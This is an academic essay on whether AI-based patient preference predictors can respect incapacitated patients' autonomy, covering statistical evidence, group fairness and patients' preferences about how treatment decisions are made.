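Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler replied in a 2022 paper that answers six objections to the PPP. They agree that the objection would be compelling if a predictor were meant to reason as the patient would have. But they argue that a predictor doesn't reason, and is meant to predict what she would choose. It uses birth in the Midwest as evidence that someone would refuse aggressive treatment, not as a reason to refuse it.

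The distinction is sound, and it seriously weakens the strong form. If Jane's doctors withhold the ventilator, their reason is that she would have refused it, and she would readily accept that reason. Her age is only evidence that she would have refused. Other kinds of evidence work the same way. Suppose Jane had left a hard-to-read note about ventilators, and her son took it to a handwriting expert. The expert would study the slant of the letters and how she crossed her t's. Jane never regarded her handwriting as a reason to refuse a ventilator, but nobody would think the expert had failed to respect her.

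John could reply that the expert is recovering something Jane wrote, while the predictor relies only on her resemblance to other people. That difference is real, and it is part of the wider dispute about treating people by statistics. But it doesn't support the endorsement test, because a prediction from Jane's religion also relies on her resemblance to other people, so if that reliance is the problem, using her religion is no better than using her age.

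A better argument for preferring faith to age as an input is that Jane's daughter can question a prediction that starts from faith. She might point out that her mother's Catholicism was the kind that dwells on a peaceful death, or that her mother had argued with her priest about this subject. She can say much less about a prediction that starts from age, because age played no part in her mother's thinking. When an input stands for one of the patient's reasons, people who knew her can more easily notice that the prediction is wrong. This is a good reason to prefer such inputs, but it concerns accuracy and wouldn't justify leaving the others out.

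### What belongs to a person's life

John might still insist that a stand-in should use only inputs the person endorses, even when this makes mistakes more likely. Jardas and colleagues answer that a predictor can't violate its patients' sovereignty, because the patients are making no decisions. It could still reduce non-alienation, the fit between a person's life and her own commitments, but only through something that is part of that life.

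Jardas and colleagues argue that much of what happens in the world, including some things a person cares about deeply, is not part of that person's life. The First World War devastated Belgium, but that devastation is not part of the life of a child born there today. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions and strongly wanting her to succeed. A friend who then helped the stranger would be kind, but would not be respecting Parfit's autonomy. Her success would become part of his life if he worked for it, or if she later used it to help him. From this, Jardas and colleagues conclude that a person's life consists of her effect on the world and its effect on her. If Jane's son chooses a breathing tube for her, the tube affects her, but his reasons for choosing it are neither something she does nor something that happens to her, so on this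 view they have no bearing on her autonomy.

In the test case, Tilquin is unconscious after a car accident, and her surrogate, Suarez, has to choose between supportive care until she dies and intensive care. It is unclear which is medically better, and he doesn't know which she would want. But he knows that she was not proud of her place of birth and did not want anyone to consider it in decisions about her. A technician tells him that the Patient Preference Predictor has a 75% chance of matching her preference if he enters her place of birth, and a 55% chance if he doesn't.

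Jardas and colleagues say that if Suarez cares only about her autonomy, he should enter it. Leaving it out would instead respect her process preference, meaning her wish about how he decides. They think autonomy usually matters more than such preferences, but that a strong preference can sometimes matter more.

The numbers in the case support their side. A coin flip between the two options would be right half the time, so leaving out the place of birth removes four-fifths of the predictor's advantage over a coin. Among 1,000 such patients, 200 more would receive treatment they didn't want. One way to weigh this is to compare how much the wish mattered to Tilquin with how much she cared about getting the treatment she preferred. Using the place of birth raises her chance of getting that treatment by 20 points, so on this simple reckoning, Suarez should leave the place of birth out only if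 the wish mattered to her at least a fifth as much as the treatment did. If the chances had been 75% and 73%, the wish would need to matter only a fiftieth as much, and Suarez could easily justify honoring it.

The wish may still be part of her autonomy. Suppose Tilquin left her home town at 17, changed her accent and spent years campaigning against employers who turned people away because of where they came from. Jardas and colleagues hold that the stranger's success becomes part of Parfit's life once he works for it. By the same reasoning, not being judged by her birthplace is part of Tilquin's life, and Suarez would be undoing some of what she worked for. Jardas and colleagues could accept this and reply that few patients are like her, which is probably true. But a surrogate's reasoning would then sometimes be relevant to autonomy, and the surrogate would have to look at the patient's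 history to find out when.

O'Neil's commentary on their paper suggests another way to resist. O'Neil thinks it isn't obvious what could be wrong with a predictor that improved accuracy, but finds their answer to the endorsement objection provocative enough to question. O'Neil defines a substituted judgment as the decision that best reflects both a patient's values and the beliefs bound up with her identity. Tilquin may have believed, as part of her sense of who she was, that her birthplace revealed nothing about her. If so, a surrogate who enters her birthplace is acting against a belief he is supposed to reflect, even though the statistics show that it is false. Her objection would then be part of substituted judgment, which Jardas and colleagues had not allowed. This doesn't settle what Suarez should do, since Tilquin's values also count and they favor the more accurate prediction.

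*Response to commentaries* (Wasserman and Wendler 2023) answers four commentaries on the paper. Earp and colleagues (2025), who include Wendler, agree that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences. This need not be a retreat, because on the endorsed life approach, which Wendler also helped develop, what matters beyond preferences is the life the patient valued. A surrogate can fail to promote that life by satisfying a phobia, but not by choosing the right treatment on the basis of the wrong facts.

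Tilquin objected to the use of her birthplace, so it fails both forms of the test. If she had been indifferent to it, like Jane and Marion, only the strong form would exclude it, and Suarez would have to accept a 45% chance of error instead of 25% to spare her an insult she would never have felt. It is hard to see how this would respect her. The weak form avoids the problem because it reduces accuracy only where the patient would have minded.

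### The game show and the birthday present

Jardas and colleagues add a thought experiment in which a married couple goes on a game show. One spouse hears a series of difficult medical cases and has to guess what the other would want in each. They win a million dollars if every guess is right and nothing otherwise. Jardas and colleagues assume that almost everyone would want their spouse to guess by whatever method works best, even if it uses facts they don't regard as reasons. They think most patients feel the same way about treatment, and cite surveys in which most patients cared more about getting the treatment they wanted than about how others chose it.

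The prize makes this result almost inevitable. A million dollars is worth the same however the couple wins it, and a single mistake loses all of it, so the contestants have no reason to care about anything except accuracy. Their answers also exist before the game begins, whereas Jane may never have formed a view. John offers a different comparison, in which Amazon's software might be better than his son at working out what he wants for his birthday, but he might still prefer his son to choose the present by trying to think like him. If his son got it wrong, it would at least be for the right reasons. John concedes, though, that getting the present he really wanted would have some benefit.

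A ventilator seems more like the prize than the present. A present is valuable partly because somebody thought about the person who receives it, but a ventilator will have the same effect on Jane's lungs whoever chose it and for whatever reason. In John's example, a father who prefers his son's choice wants his son to be the one who thinks about him. He probably wouldn't object if his son looked up what other men of his age had enjoyed, and he might be pleased that his son had taken the trouble. So the example supports keeping Jane's children involved more than it supports leaving her age out of the calculation.

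Even in the game show, relying on reasons a person doesn't endorse may do some harm. A woman whose husband won the million by reasoning that people from her town are too timid to refuse treatment would keep the money, but she might resent him for seeing her that way, and his being right wouldn't excuse it. Jane could have the same complaint about the use of her age. That complaint would matter, but surely not enough to justify an extra one-in-ten chance of the wrong decision about the ventilator.

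### Can a machine appreciate a reason?

Suppose the hospital restricts its predictor to Jane's faith. The predictor would still use "Catholic, attends weekly" only as a number in a formula. Earp and colleagues (2024) attribute to John and Sharadin the objection that a predictor cannot respect a patient because, as a machine, it cannot *appreciate* the reasons and values behind her preferences. This objection would apply even if every fact the predictor used passed the endorsement test, because it concerns the stand-in itself rather than the facts it may use.

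Starke and Jox (2024) develop the objection in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*. They argue that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding and applying her personal reasoning, which people learn through a close relationship with her. They also think that autonomy depends on consciousness, subjectivity and free will, and that only another autonomous agent can fully respect it. They nevertheless later helped build a machine-learning patient preference predictor, which was tested on Swiss data.

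Earp and colleagues reply that this holds machines to a higher standard than people. If a surrogate correctly reports what a patient wanted, based on a recent conversation, but doesn't know why, hardly anyone would say the surrogate had failed to respect the patient. In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues consider whether a grandfather would want treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovering his full mental and emotional capacities. Knowing his preference helps his family respect his autonomy, even if they never understood his reasons. Earp and colleagues add that many patients can't explain their own preferences when clinicians ask, so there may be no clearly stated reasoning for a surrogate to understand.

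This shows that a stand-in can respect someone without appreciating her reasons. But the grandfather had already thought the question through and told his family what he wanted. They only had to pass on his answer, much as an interpreter can translate a refusal without sympathising with it. A P4 would mostly face questions that the patient never answered. Suppose the grandfather has a 30% chance of full recovery, or will probably recover his mind but never speak again. His family now has to extend what he said to a case he didn't mention, and it helps a great deal to know whether he was afraid of confusion or of being a burden. Understanding his reasons matters here because it leads to better answers. If a machine extended his wishes more accurately without understanding them, this argument would favor the machine.

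Earp and colleagues also doubt that close relationships give surrogates much insight into a patient's reasons, since surrogates predict patients' choices so poorly. But knowing someone's reasons is often not enough to predict her choice, so poor predictions don't show that relatives fail to know the reasons. Jane's daughter might know exactly why her mother prized her independence and still misjudge how much of it she would have given up for another year of life.

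Starke and Jox's claim about the kind of agent does not depend on accuracy, so better predictions can't answer it. But it assumes that the machine itself has to respect Jane. Her doctors and children are autonomous agents, and they can take her reasons seriously while using a prediction, just as a doctor can respect a patient while using a thermometer. Starke and Jox anticipate this reply and think it unrealistic. They argue that once a predictor had proved more accurate than surrogates, surrogates would be neither able nor allowed to go against it, and the machine would in effect decide. That could happen with a very accurate predictor. It's a much weaker worry about one that is right 70% of the time, because a daughter with a good reason to disagree could sensibly overrule it.

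They are right, though, that a relative who favored or opposed life support depending on how the doctor phrased the question would soon lose any role in the decision, and that language models sometimes behave this way. Rejecting a P4 for this reason is not a double standard, because the same behavior would disqualify a human.

### Are personal data enough?

Earp and colleagues argue that the P4 does better than the PPP on either form of the test because it uses information specific to the patient. In 2025 they stressed that it draws on the patient's own recorded expressions and behaviour. But a fact can be specific to a person without being one of her reasons. A list of everything Jane bought last year is specific to her, but she would not accept anything on it as a reason to refuse a ventilator.

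In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Beatrice Marchegiani argues that accuracy is not enough, because the purpose of personalising a predictor was to ground its answers in the patient's own expressed beliefs and commitments. A language model might first be trained on general text that links Chinese takeaways and horror films with refusing life support after brain damage. If developers then fine-tuned it on the records of a woman who enjoys both, it might predict that she would refuse. All the data about her would be personal, but the inference would be based on other people, as in a PPP. This prediction fails under the strong form of the requirement but passes under the weak form unless she would have minded. Most people probably would mind if they learned that their taste in food had influenced a decision about their life support.

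Starke and Jox describe a similar failure, in which a fine-tuned model falls back on the view most common in its general training data but words it in the patient's favourite phrases, so her family would hear a stranger's opinion in her voice. Earp and colleagues (2026) regard this as a technical problem, since developers can choose how strongly the personal material influences the model. They want to settle it by building and testing a P4. Tests can show how often its predictions are right, but not what a particular prediction about Jane rested on. Marchegiani points out that fine-tuning spreads the personal data through the whole network, and that researchers have no reliable way to trace an answer back to the email that prompted it. So even if some of a P4's predictions pass the endorsement test, Jane's children couldn't tell which ones.

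It is also hard to stop a predictor from using a fact the patient wants ignored. If Tilquin had asked that nobody consider her birthplace, a hospital using a PPP could leave that field blank. A P4 trained on her emails would still pick it up from the names of her old school friends and perhaps from her spelling. Earp and colleagues would let patients exclude whole sources of data, such as social media, but the fact Tilquin objects to turns up in all of them.

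Text about a patient's values may misrepresent what she endorses. Marchegiani imagines Alice, paralysed and brain-damaged after a car crash, who for most of her life belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. Recently she told a close friend that she was losing her faith and rethinking the question, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A model that learns from the frequency of her own statements would probably predict that she wanted to stay on life support, and that prediction would rest on a view she was abandoning. Giving private conversations more weight in training wouldn't help, because she expressed both views in private.

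Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could state reasons to help people check its grounds. For example, it might report an email that a man sent to a friend in June 1990, after a stroke had left the friend's father unable to communicate. The man wrote that he would not want doctors to prolong his own life in such a condition. Earp and colleagues call this a relevant reason, though not a decisive one. The example is good, but almost all of its value comes from the email. A language model can also produce a plausible reason that played no part in its prediction, or cite an email that nobody wrote. Finding the email would give the family a reason the man would recognise, whatever led the model to it, but the model's report alone would not.

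Marchegiani would therefore keep the search but drop the prediction. Her proposed *Patient Preference Retriever* would search the patient's messages and records and show the family exact quotations from the patient, each with its date, source and a link. It would group the quotations by whether they favor or oppose the treatment, and leave the decision to the family and doctors. This comes closer than a P4 to meeting the strong form, because the family reads the patient's own words. The drawback is a loss of privacy, since the family might also read things the patient had kept from them.

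The grouping, however, brings back some of what the retriever was supposed to avoid. In Marchegiani's illustration, the system lists Alice's organ donor registration as a sign that she might not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, and a remark that faith was a big part of who she was as a sign that she might have. Neither conclusion follows from anything Alice wrote. Many organ donors want every effort to save them, and many religious people refuse ventilators. The system could sort these items only by assuming that Alice was like other donors and other believers. The family would do better with the quotations unsorted. Jane's daughter could then read that her mother's faith mattered to her, and use what she knows of that faith to judge whether it favored treatment.

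## Is it wrong to treat someone by statistics about people like them?

Anyone who takes Alice's donor registration as a sign that she would refuse life support is inferring her wishes from those of other donors. Courts have dealt with such inferences for much longer than hospitals have, and they usually refuse to decide a case on one, even when it is very likely to be correct.

### The Blue Bus

The puzzle goes back to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). A bus forced a woman driving through Winthrop into a parked car, and she could describe it only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Just one company had a franchise to run a bus line on that street, so the bus was probably that company's, but a private or chartered bus could have used the street too. The court ruled for the company. It held that favorable odds are not enough, because the court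 must actually believe the claim. For example, the fact that only a minority of men die of cancer wouldn't justify a finding that a particular man did not die of it.

Sharadin uses a sharper version, the Blue Bus problem, in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*. A blue bus hits a car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the city's blue buses, and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. If the witness is right 70% of the time, there is still a 98% chance that it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In a civil case, the plaintiff only has to show that her claim is more likely than not. Yet most American courts would want evidence about this particular bus before holding the Blue Bus Company liable, even if its share were 99.9%.

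*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares eyewitness testimony with equally strong statistical evidence. A court can find against a bus company on the testimony of a witness who is right 70% of the time, but not on the fact that the company runs 70% of the buses, although it would be wrong equally often either way.

Sharadin argues that preference predictors raise the same problem, because a hospital would be drawing a high-stakes conclusion about one patient from figures about other people. If a 99% probability isn't enough to make a bus company pay for a crash, it is hard to see why it should be enough to decide whether Jane lives. He illustrates this with a case in which doctors override a patient's written refusal because of a statistic, though nobody has proposed doing that.

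### An injury or only an insult?

Sharadin considers two explanations of what seems wrong. One, the *autonomy diagnosis*, is that relying on statistics treats a person's preferences as if her group membership fixed them. But people form preferences for reasons and can revise them, and few would say they refuse palliative care because they are white, unmarried graduates in their thirties. Similarly, a verdict against the Blue Bus Company based on its market share treats a driver's negligence as the product of that share, when the company's training and policies matter instead.

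According to the *debunking diagnosis*, treating someone by statistics about people like them isn't wrong, and people only think they have been insulted. Sharadin imagines a guest who brings wine instead of beer because his host listens to National Public Radio (NPR), whose listeners tend to prefer wine. When she asks why he chose wine, he says, "Well, I know you listen to NPR!" She may be offended because he seems to think her carefully cultivated taste is just a by-product of her listening habits. But if he adds that he wanted to bring something she would like and had learned what NPR listeners tend to drink, she would be unreasonable to stay offended. He assumed some connection between radio and wine, which doesn't imply that she had no say in what she liked.

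Sharadin leans towards the debunking diagnosis. Outside influences affect every choice, so a definition of autonomy strict enough to condemn the guest would leave almost nobody with autonomous preferences. Jardas and colleagues similarly reply that using a predictor doesn't require assuming that its inputs cause anyone's choice, let alone fully determine it. Being born in the Midwest might predict refusal only because people there are more reluctant to burden others.

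Sharadin expects the same solution in court and in hospital because the problem has the same structure in both. His firm conclusion is that people should worry about preference predictors if they think courts are right to reject the bus figures, but need not otherwise.

The wine story explains well why people take offence, but not what the courts do. A bus company has no cultivated taste to insult, and the plaintiff wouldn't change the verdict by explaining her statistics politely. If the courts are right, the bus figures must lack something else.

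### What the bus figures lack

Enoch and colleagues suggest that beliefs based only on statistics lack *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. Suppose someone buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Before she sees the results, she can be nearly certain that she lost, but she doesn't know it. Suppose instead that her ticket had a better chance, but she has checked the numbers in a newspaper. The remaining chance that she won is again one in a million, but this time she knows she lost, because if she had won, the newspaper would probably have printed her numbers. Likewise, if the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the market shares would have been the same.

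Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) looks instead for a causal connection between the evidence and the event. In her example, a cab drives a woman off the road, and Red Cab runs six of every ten cabs in town. A witness who saw a red cab would connect the company to the accident, because the cab's color would explain what he saw. So would a drunken staff party that evening, since it would help explain the accident. If a red cab crashed four blocks further on and its driver seemed drunk, his drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the town's cabs has no such connection to the accident, though some statistics do have one. If people of one race make up a far smaller share of a firm's workforce than of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that gap and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

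Neither account works as a definition. Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* gives a counterexample to each, both set at events where 70% of the spectators got in without paying. Sarah sneaked in, but otherwise would have watched the game in a pub, so no camera would have recorded her at the event and no court would have found her liable. The finding against her is therefore sensitive, even though the only evidence is her presence and the 70% figure. Hannah climbed the fence first and others copied her, so her act helped to cause the 70% figure. It still seems wrong to hold either woman liable on this evidence. Enoch and colleagues claim only that sensitivity captures the difference in enough central cases, and this weaker claim still shows how evidence about Jane can differ.

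| Evidence that Jane would refuse | Would it probably have been different if she had wanted the ventilator? | Causal link to her preference |
|---|---|---|
| Her age | No | Possible: watching friends die may have changed her mind |
| Going to Mass every week | Perhaps | Possible: her faith may explain both |
| What she buys | No | None known |
| A letter refusing ventilators | Yes | Her preference led her to write it |

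Thomson's account allows more of the PPP's inputs than Enoch and colleagues' account does, because a fact can help explain a preference without varying with it.

### Does a P4 do better?

A P4's prediction is sensitive only if Jane's texts would have been different had she wanted something else, and the model's answer would have changed with them. Her letter meets the first condition, but her shopping history doesn't, and more training can't change that. Developers can partly test the second condition by reversing what the letter says and running the model again. If the prediction stays the same, it must have come from something other than what the letter says.

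A P4 that fails either condition is essentially a PPP with a narrower *reference class*, the group whose statistics a predictor applies to an individual. Jane belongs to many such classes, including women of 84, weekly churchgoers and people who write emails like hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* lists the problem of choosing between them separately from the problem of naked statistics. Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem of choosing, because the class of people exactly like Jane contains only Jane, and there are no statistics about her choices on ventilators, so any model must also draw on other people's words and choices.

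Funer and Hempeler conclude that a P4's output is always an inference from correlations, and so differs in kind from a preference that the patient formed, reflected on and authorised for later use. The same is true of her son's best guess. Other critics wanted the P4 to rest on causal knowledge, as gene therapies do, and to match the patient's preferences with certainty. Earp and colleagues answer that few medical decisions meet that standard, since doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why.

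It is also doubtful that sensitivity is worth a loss of accuracy. Enoch and colleagues imagine a parent choosing between two criminal justice systems for her children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. They attribute the courts' caution about statistical evidence to incentives instead. If a court fined spectators because most of the crowd hadn't paid, each spectator would face the same fine whether she had paid or not, so the fine would give nobody a reason to buy a ticket. Jane's doctors aren't trying to influence what she prefers, so this reason for caution doesn't apply to them. If Enoch and colleagues are right, Sharadin's parity between law and medicine fails, and courts can reject the bus figures while hospitals use predictors.

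Sensitivity does affect who bears the mistakes, however. Suppose 90% of patients who share Jane's known characteristics would refuse a ventilator. A PPP that used only those characteristics would predict refusal for all of them, so it would be wrong about every one of the ten in each hundred who wanted treatment. If the hospital instead relied on letters that gave each patient's wishes correctly 90% of the time, it would make the same number of mistakes, but those ten patients would be as likely as the others to get what they wanted.

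### Defaults and patients with no relatives

Jardas and colleagues give further reasons why hospitals needn't share the courts' reluctance. The PPP would use all the available predictors, including any specific to the patient, so it would rarely rest on a single statistic. And a hospital would ignore what the family knows only if it followed the prediction over their objections.

Jardas and colleagues also point out that courts presume the defendant is not guilty or not liable until the evidence overcomes that presumption. Doctors had a similar default of prolonging life fifty years ago, but now there is often no preferred course for a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. The presumption alone can't explain the Blue Bus verdict, because 99% is far more than a civil plaintiff needs. But a court that rejects the figures can leave things as they are, while a hospital that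 rejects a prediction still has to decide whether to start the ventilator, with less evidence. The reply is weakest for resuscitation, the choice the Swiss predictor was built to predict, because Jardas and colleagues accept that resuscitating is still the default.

Sharadin's 2019 article comments on a case that tests their view that a PPP is least objectionable for patients whom nobody knows. Those are also the patients for whom its predictions rest most heavily on statistics alone. Mr T is 88 and Black, and throat cancer has spread to his brain. He can't speak and has no family or friends. He will probably die within weeks without a feeding tube and an opening in his windpipe, and within six months even with them. One of his doctors has read that Black patients tend to prefer more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether to conclude that Mr T would want the procedures.

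It is hard to call this the least objectionable use of statistics, since it would rely mostly on race. But ignoring the finding wouldn't treat Mr T as more of an individual, because his doctors would then have to ask what a reasonable person would want. That is also a judgment about people in general, probably based on people like the doctors.

### Which facts, and how much weight?

Sharadin would exclude two kinds of input. The first is plainly false beliefs, as when victims of long-term domestic abuse refuse palliative care because they think their suffering matters less than other people's. The second is facts too peripheral to a person's identity to decide whether she lives, such as whether she prefers football to basketball. A woman with such a false belief might really refuse palliative care, so a model that leaves the belief out no longer aims to predict the choice she would make.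 It comes closer to Phillips and Wendler's endorsed life approach.

Sharadin also doubts that anyone could find a principled weight for each fact about a patient. He can't imagine data showing that ethnicity should always count, say, a third as much as religion for Asian Catholics. His worry is overstated if accuracy is the only aim, because statisticians can fit the weights to the survey answers and let them vary between patients. But it is serious if the weights are supposed to reflect how much each fact mattered to the patient, which a population survey can't show.

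Reasonable people will therefore build different models. When the models disagree about a patient, Sharadin suggests giving them equal weight, much as a hospital might ask a patient's new spouse and her adult child to decide together. For Jane, if one model gives a 60% chance of refusal and another gives 40%, the predictions cancel out. He also suggests treating the predictions as independent evidence. This is even riskier than treating a surrogate and a predictor that way, because if both models learned from the same survey, the second may add almost nothing.

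### Fairness between groups

Race raises a further difficulty, because the records a model learns from may reflect how hospitals have treated people as well as what those people wanted. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, gives the example of do-not-resuscitate orders. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely to have them than white patients, which reflects historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. A model could learn from this that a Black patient probably wouldn't want such an order, with no information about whether mistrust or culture applied in his case.

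One standard measure of fairness, *demographic parity*, would have the system recommend these orders at the same rate for each group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of white patients and 20% of Black patients want one. If the system recommended orders for 30% of each group, then in every 100 white patients it would miss at least 10 who wanted one, and in every 100 Black patients it would recommend one to at least 10 who didn't. Equal error rates are a better aim, but Ahmad would penalise unwanted orders more heavily than missing ones, because an unwanted order can end a life, while doctors or relatives can still correct a missing one. That seems right in most cases, though reviving a patient into a condition she dreaded also does harm that is hard to undo.

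*Counterfactual fairness* requires that a prediction stay the same if only the patient's race changes, which would rule out the inference about Mr T. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* describes growing scrutiny of race as an input to clinical models. But if Black and white patients do want different things, leaving race out of a model trained mostly on white respondents would move its predictions for Black patients towards what white patients want.

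A predictor's overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a minority. If it is right for 73% of the majority and 43% of a minority that makes up a tenth of patients, it is right for 70% of all patients. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, describes the same limitation for patients whose preferences are unusual for their age or gender, or whom the training data represent poorly because of migration or culture.

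Ahmad expects models based on an individual patient's data to do much better. But a P4 would still start from a general language model, and *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave biased answers to a substantial proportion of test questions. The bias appeared across ethnicity, age and diagnosis, and affected answers about advance care planning and where patients would prefer to die. The researchers designed the questions to provoke bias, so the results show that it can occur, but not how often it would in practice.

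Checking a predictor for bias is easiest when the outcome is on record. In *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions with actual deaths among 43,274 patients and found no statistical evidence of racial bias. An unconscious patient's wishes are not on record, so an audit of a PPP would have to compare its predictions with people's answers to hypothetical questions, group by group. To measure an accuracy of about 70% to within five points, researchers would need about 320 people from each group. A group of 320 Black men over 80 would be more than a sixth the size of the entire Swiss sample, and few of the men who took part would be as alone as Mr T.

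## What if the person cares how the decision is made?

Even if a hospital audited its predictor and found it equally accurate for every group, some patients would object to it. Others would accept it but want a particular relative kept out of the decision, or care more about sparing their children the burden of deciding than about which treatment they received. These are all preferences about how the decision is made, and a stand-in can violate them while choosing exactly the treatment the patient wanted.

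### Adam's mother

In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz (2022) bases an objection to predictors on such cases. He calls the preferences "second-order", but they are about how other people work out what treatment someone wants, unlike Frankfurt's desires about desires.

His example is Adam, who hasn't spoken to his mother for years and feels very strongly that she should have no say if he ever can't decide for himself. Adam has a severe brain haemorrhage. His mother is convinced that he would not want life support, and all his other relatives are convinced that he would. She is right, but nobody can tell, because Adam never signed a directive or told anyone what treatment he wanted. If the hospital respects his wish about his mother, the other relatives decide and he stays on life support. If it aims only to give him the treatment he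 would have chosen, and a predictor correctly identifies it, his life support ends.

Mainz thinks it would be worse to ignore Adam's wish about his mother. He argues that respect for autonomy gives doctors a reason to respect both kinds of preference, and that without evidence of which is stronger, they have no principled reason to put the treatment preference first.

The example doesn't quite show what Mainz needs, though. A predictor that uses facts such as Adam's age and religion gives his mother no say, even though its prediction matches her view, so a hospital that followed it would respect both of Adam's wishes. For a real conflict, Adam would have to object to the predictor itself, perhaps because he hated the idea of a computer deciding whether he lived.

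It also matters why Adam wants his mother excluded. He may think that she no longer knows him. In that case he wants her excluded so that he gets the right treatment, and he would presumably change his mind if he learned that she alone had understood him. Or he may not want her to have power over him again, however well she would use it, and then his wish stands even if she is right. His doctors don't know that she is right, so either way they should keep her from deciding. It is less clear whether they may ask her what Adam used to say about illness. Answering would give her much less power than deciding, but he might have meant to rule out both.

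### Predicting whether someone would want a prediction

Most patients will never have said whether they object to predictors. Mainz suggests that predicting whether they would object may matter as much for their autonomy as predicting which treatment they would choose. But the best way to predict this may be to use the predictor. The hospital then has to ask whether the patient would have wanted the predictor used for that question, and so on without end.

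This kind of regress is a problem only if the hospital must complete all the later steps before it can take the first, and it probably doesn't have to. Mainz himself allows that people may not care as much about the higher levels. Jane might well have had a view on whether a computer should predict which treatment she would want. She is unlikely to have had a separate view on whether a computer should predict *that* view, and a hospital can't go against a preference she never had. If she did object at every level, she would probably be objecting each time to a machine guessing what she thinks, so the hospital would only have to learn of that objection once.

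This is slightly circular, since the hospital would have to do a little of what Jane might object to in order to find out whether she objects. People accept this elsewhere. Asking a stranger whether she minds questions is itself a question, but it imposes on her much less than an interview would. Likewise, a prediction that leads the doctors to stop using the predictor intrudes on Jane less than one that settles her treatment.

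In practice the regress may stop even sooner, because there is nothing to predict from. Researchers asked patients at a hospital in Washington, D.C. how they would want doctors to use a predictor in their own case, and none of the 13 characteristics tested was significantly associated with the answer. On that evidence, a PPP could estimate only how common such objections are in general. A P4 might do better for someone who had written about computers or doctors, but not for most people.

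As Mainz says, his regress objection applies to any way of predicting what an incapacitated patient wants, including asking her relatives. Jane's son could also wonder whether she would have wanted him to be the one to work out whether she wanted him to decide.

### Does it matter whether this counts as autonomy?

Jardas and colleagues agree that a patient's opposition to a predictor is a reason not to use it. They say it is not a reason of *autonomy*, because, as with Tilquin's birthplace, how a surrogate reaches a decision is not part of the patient's life.

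The label makes little difference when a hospital weighs one preference against another. Jardas and colleagues accept that a strong process preference can outweigh a treatment preference, and Mainz doesn't claim that process preferences always take priority. On both views, the hospital would still have to compare how strong the preferences are.

Whether a patient's objection to predictors counts as a preference or a binding refusal matters more when honoring it is inconvenient. Doctors accommodate many of a patient's wishes if they can, such as a bed by the window, but they treat her refusal of surgery as binding. If her objection to predictors is like the wish for a window bed, a hospital could override it by showing that the predictor would make the right treatment 20 percentage points more likely. That improvement would not justify overriding an objection that is like the refusal of surgery.

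Hospital practice on choosing surrogates supports Mainz here. A patient who names her sister as surrogate, to keep her mother from deciding, has made a decision only about process. The hospital follows it without asking which of the two would predict better. Accuracy can't justify this, since surrogates chosen by patients are no more accurate than those the law would assign. The better explanation is sovereignty, meaning that she has the right to settle who may decide for her. Even the criterion that Jardas and colleagues use seems to allow this, since naming a surrogate is something the patient does and coming under her mother's authority is something that happens to her. Their argument works better for the facts a surrogate privately considers than for who has the power to decide.

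If a patient refused the use of predictors while she had capacity, her refusal would therefore bind the hospital. If someone only predicts that she would refuse, that refusal matters only for non-alienation, as a predicted treatment preference does, and the hospital should weigh it against her other likely wishes.

### What patients want

Wendler, Wesley and colleagues report on the same Washington survey in *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions*. Of the 1,955 patients invited, 1,169 agreed to take it. Among the 229 who had named a surrogate, 78.2% wanted that person to decide if they lost capacity, and 21.8% wanted their doctors to. Among the 822 who had not, 66.1% wanted their family to decide and 33.9% their doctors. So nearly a third of patients wanted their doctors to decide, rather than the surrogate or family that hospitals turn to by default.

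These figures also count against Mainz's claim that his objection doesn't apply to letting doctors decide by the patient's best interests. He exempts this approach because it involves no prediction, although he rejects it for ignoring what patients want. But most people in the sample want their families to decide, and doctors would violate that process preference by deciding for them.

The survey then turned to predictors. It described a database or computer in which doctors could look up the wishes of people of the same gender and similar age, education and cultural background. At first 55% of respondents called this a good idea and 45% a bad one. The next two questions raised the possibility that it would reduce the family's stress or make the right treatment more likely. Finally, respondents said what they would want doctors to do with the prediction if a car accident left them unable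 to decide:

| Use of the prediction | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Give it to the family, who then decide | 54.1% |
| Follow it unless the family objects | 17.7% |
| Follow it even if the family objects | 7.1% |
| Don't use it | 15.2% |

The rest wanted some other approach. The usual summary, that nearly 80% of patients accept a predictor if it improves accuracy, is fair with some caveats. About a sixth of respondents skipped the question, but even if all of them were opposed, about two-thirds of the sample would still have accepted the predictor. Respondents had also just read about two possible benefits and no drawbacks, which may partly explain why only 15% refused it although 45% called it a bad idea. The table also gives only weak support for letting a prediction decide, since about 87% chose an option that leaves the family with the last word and 7% wanted the prediction to bind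 everyone.

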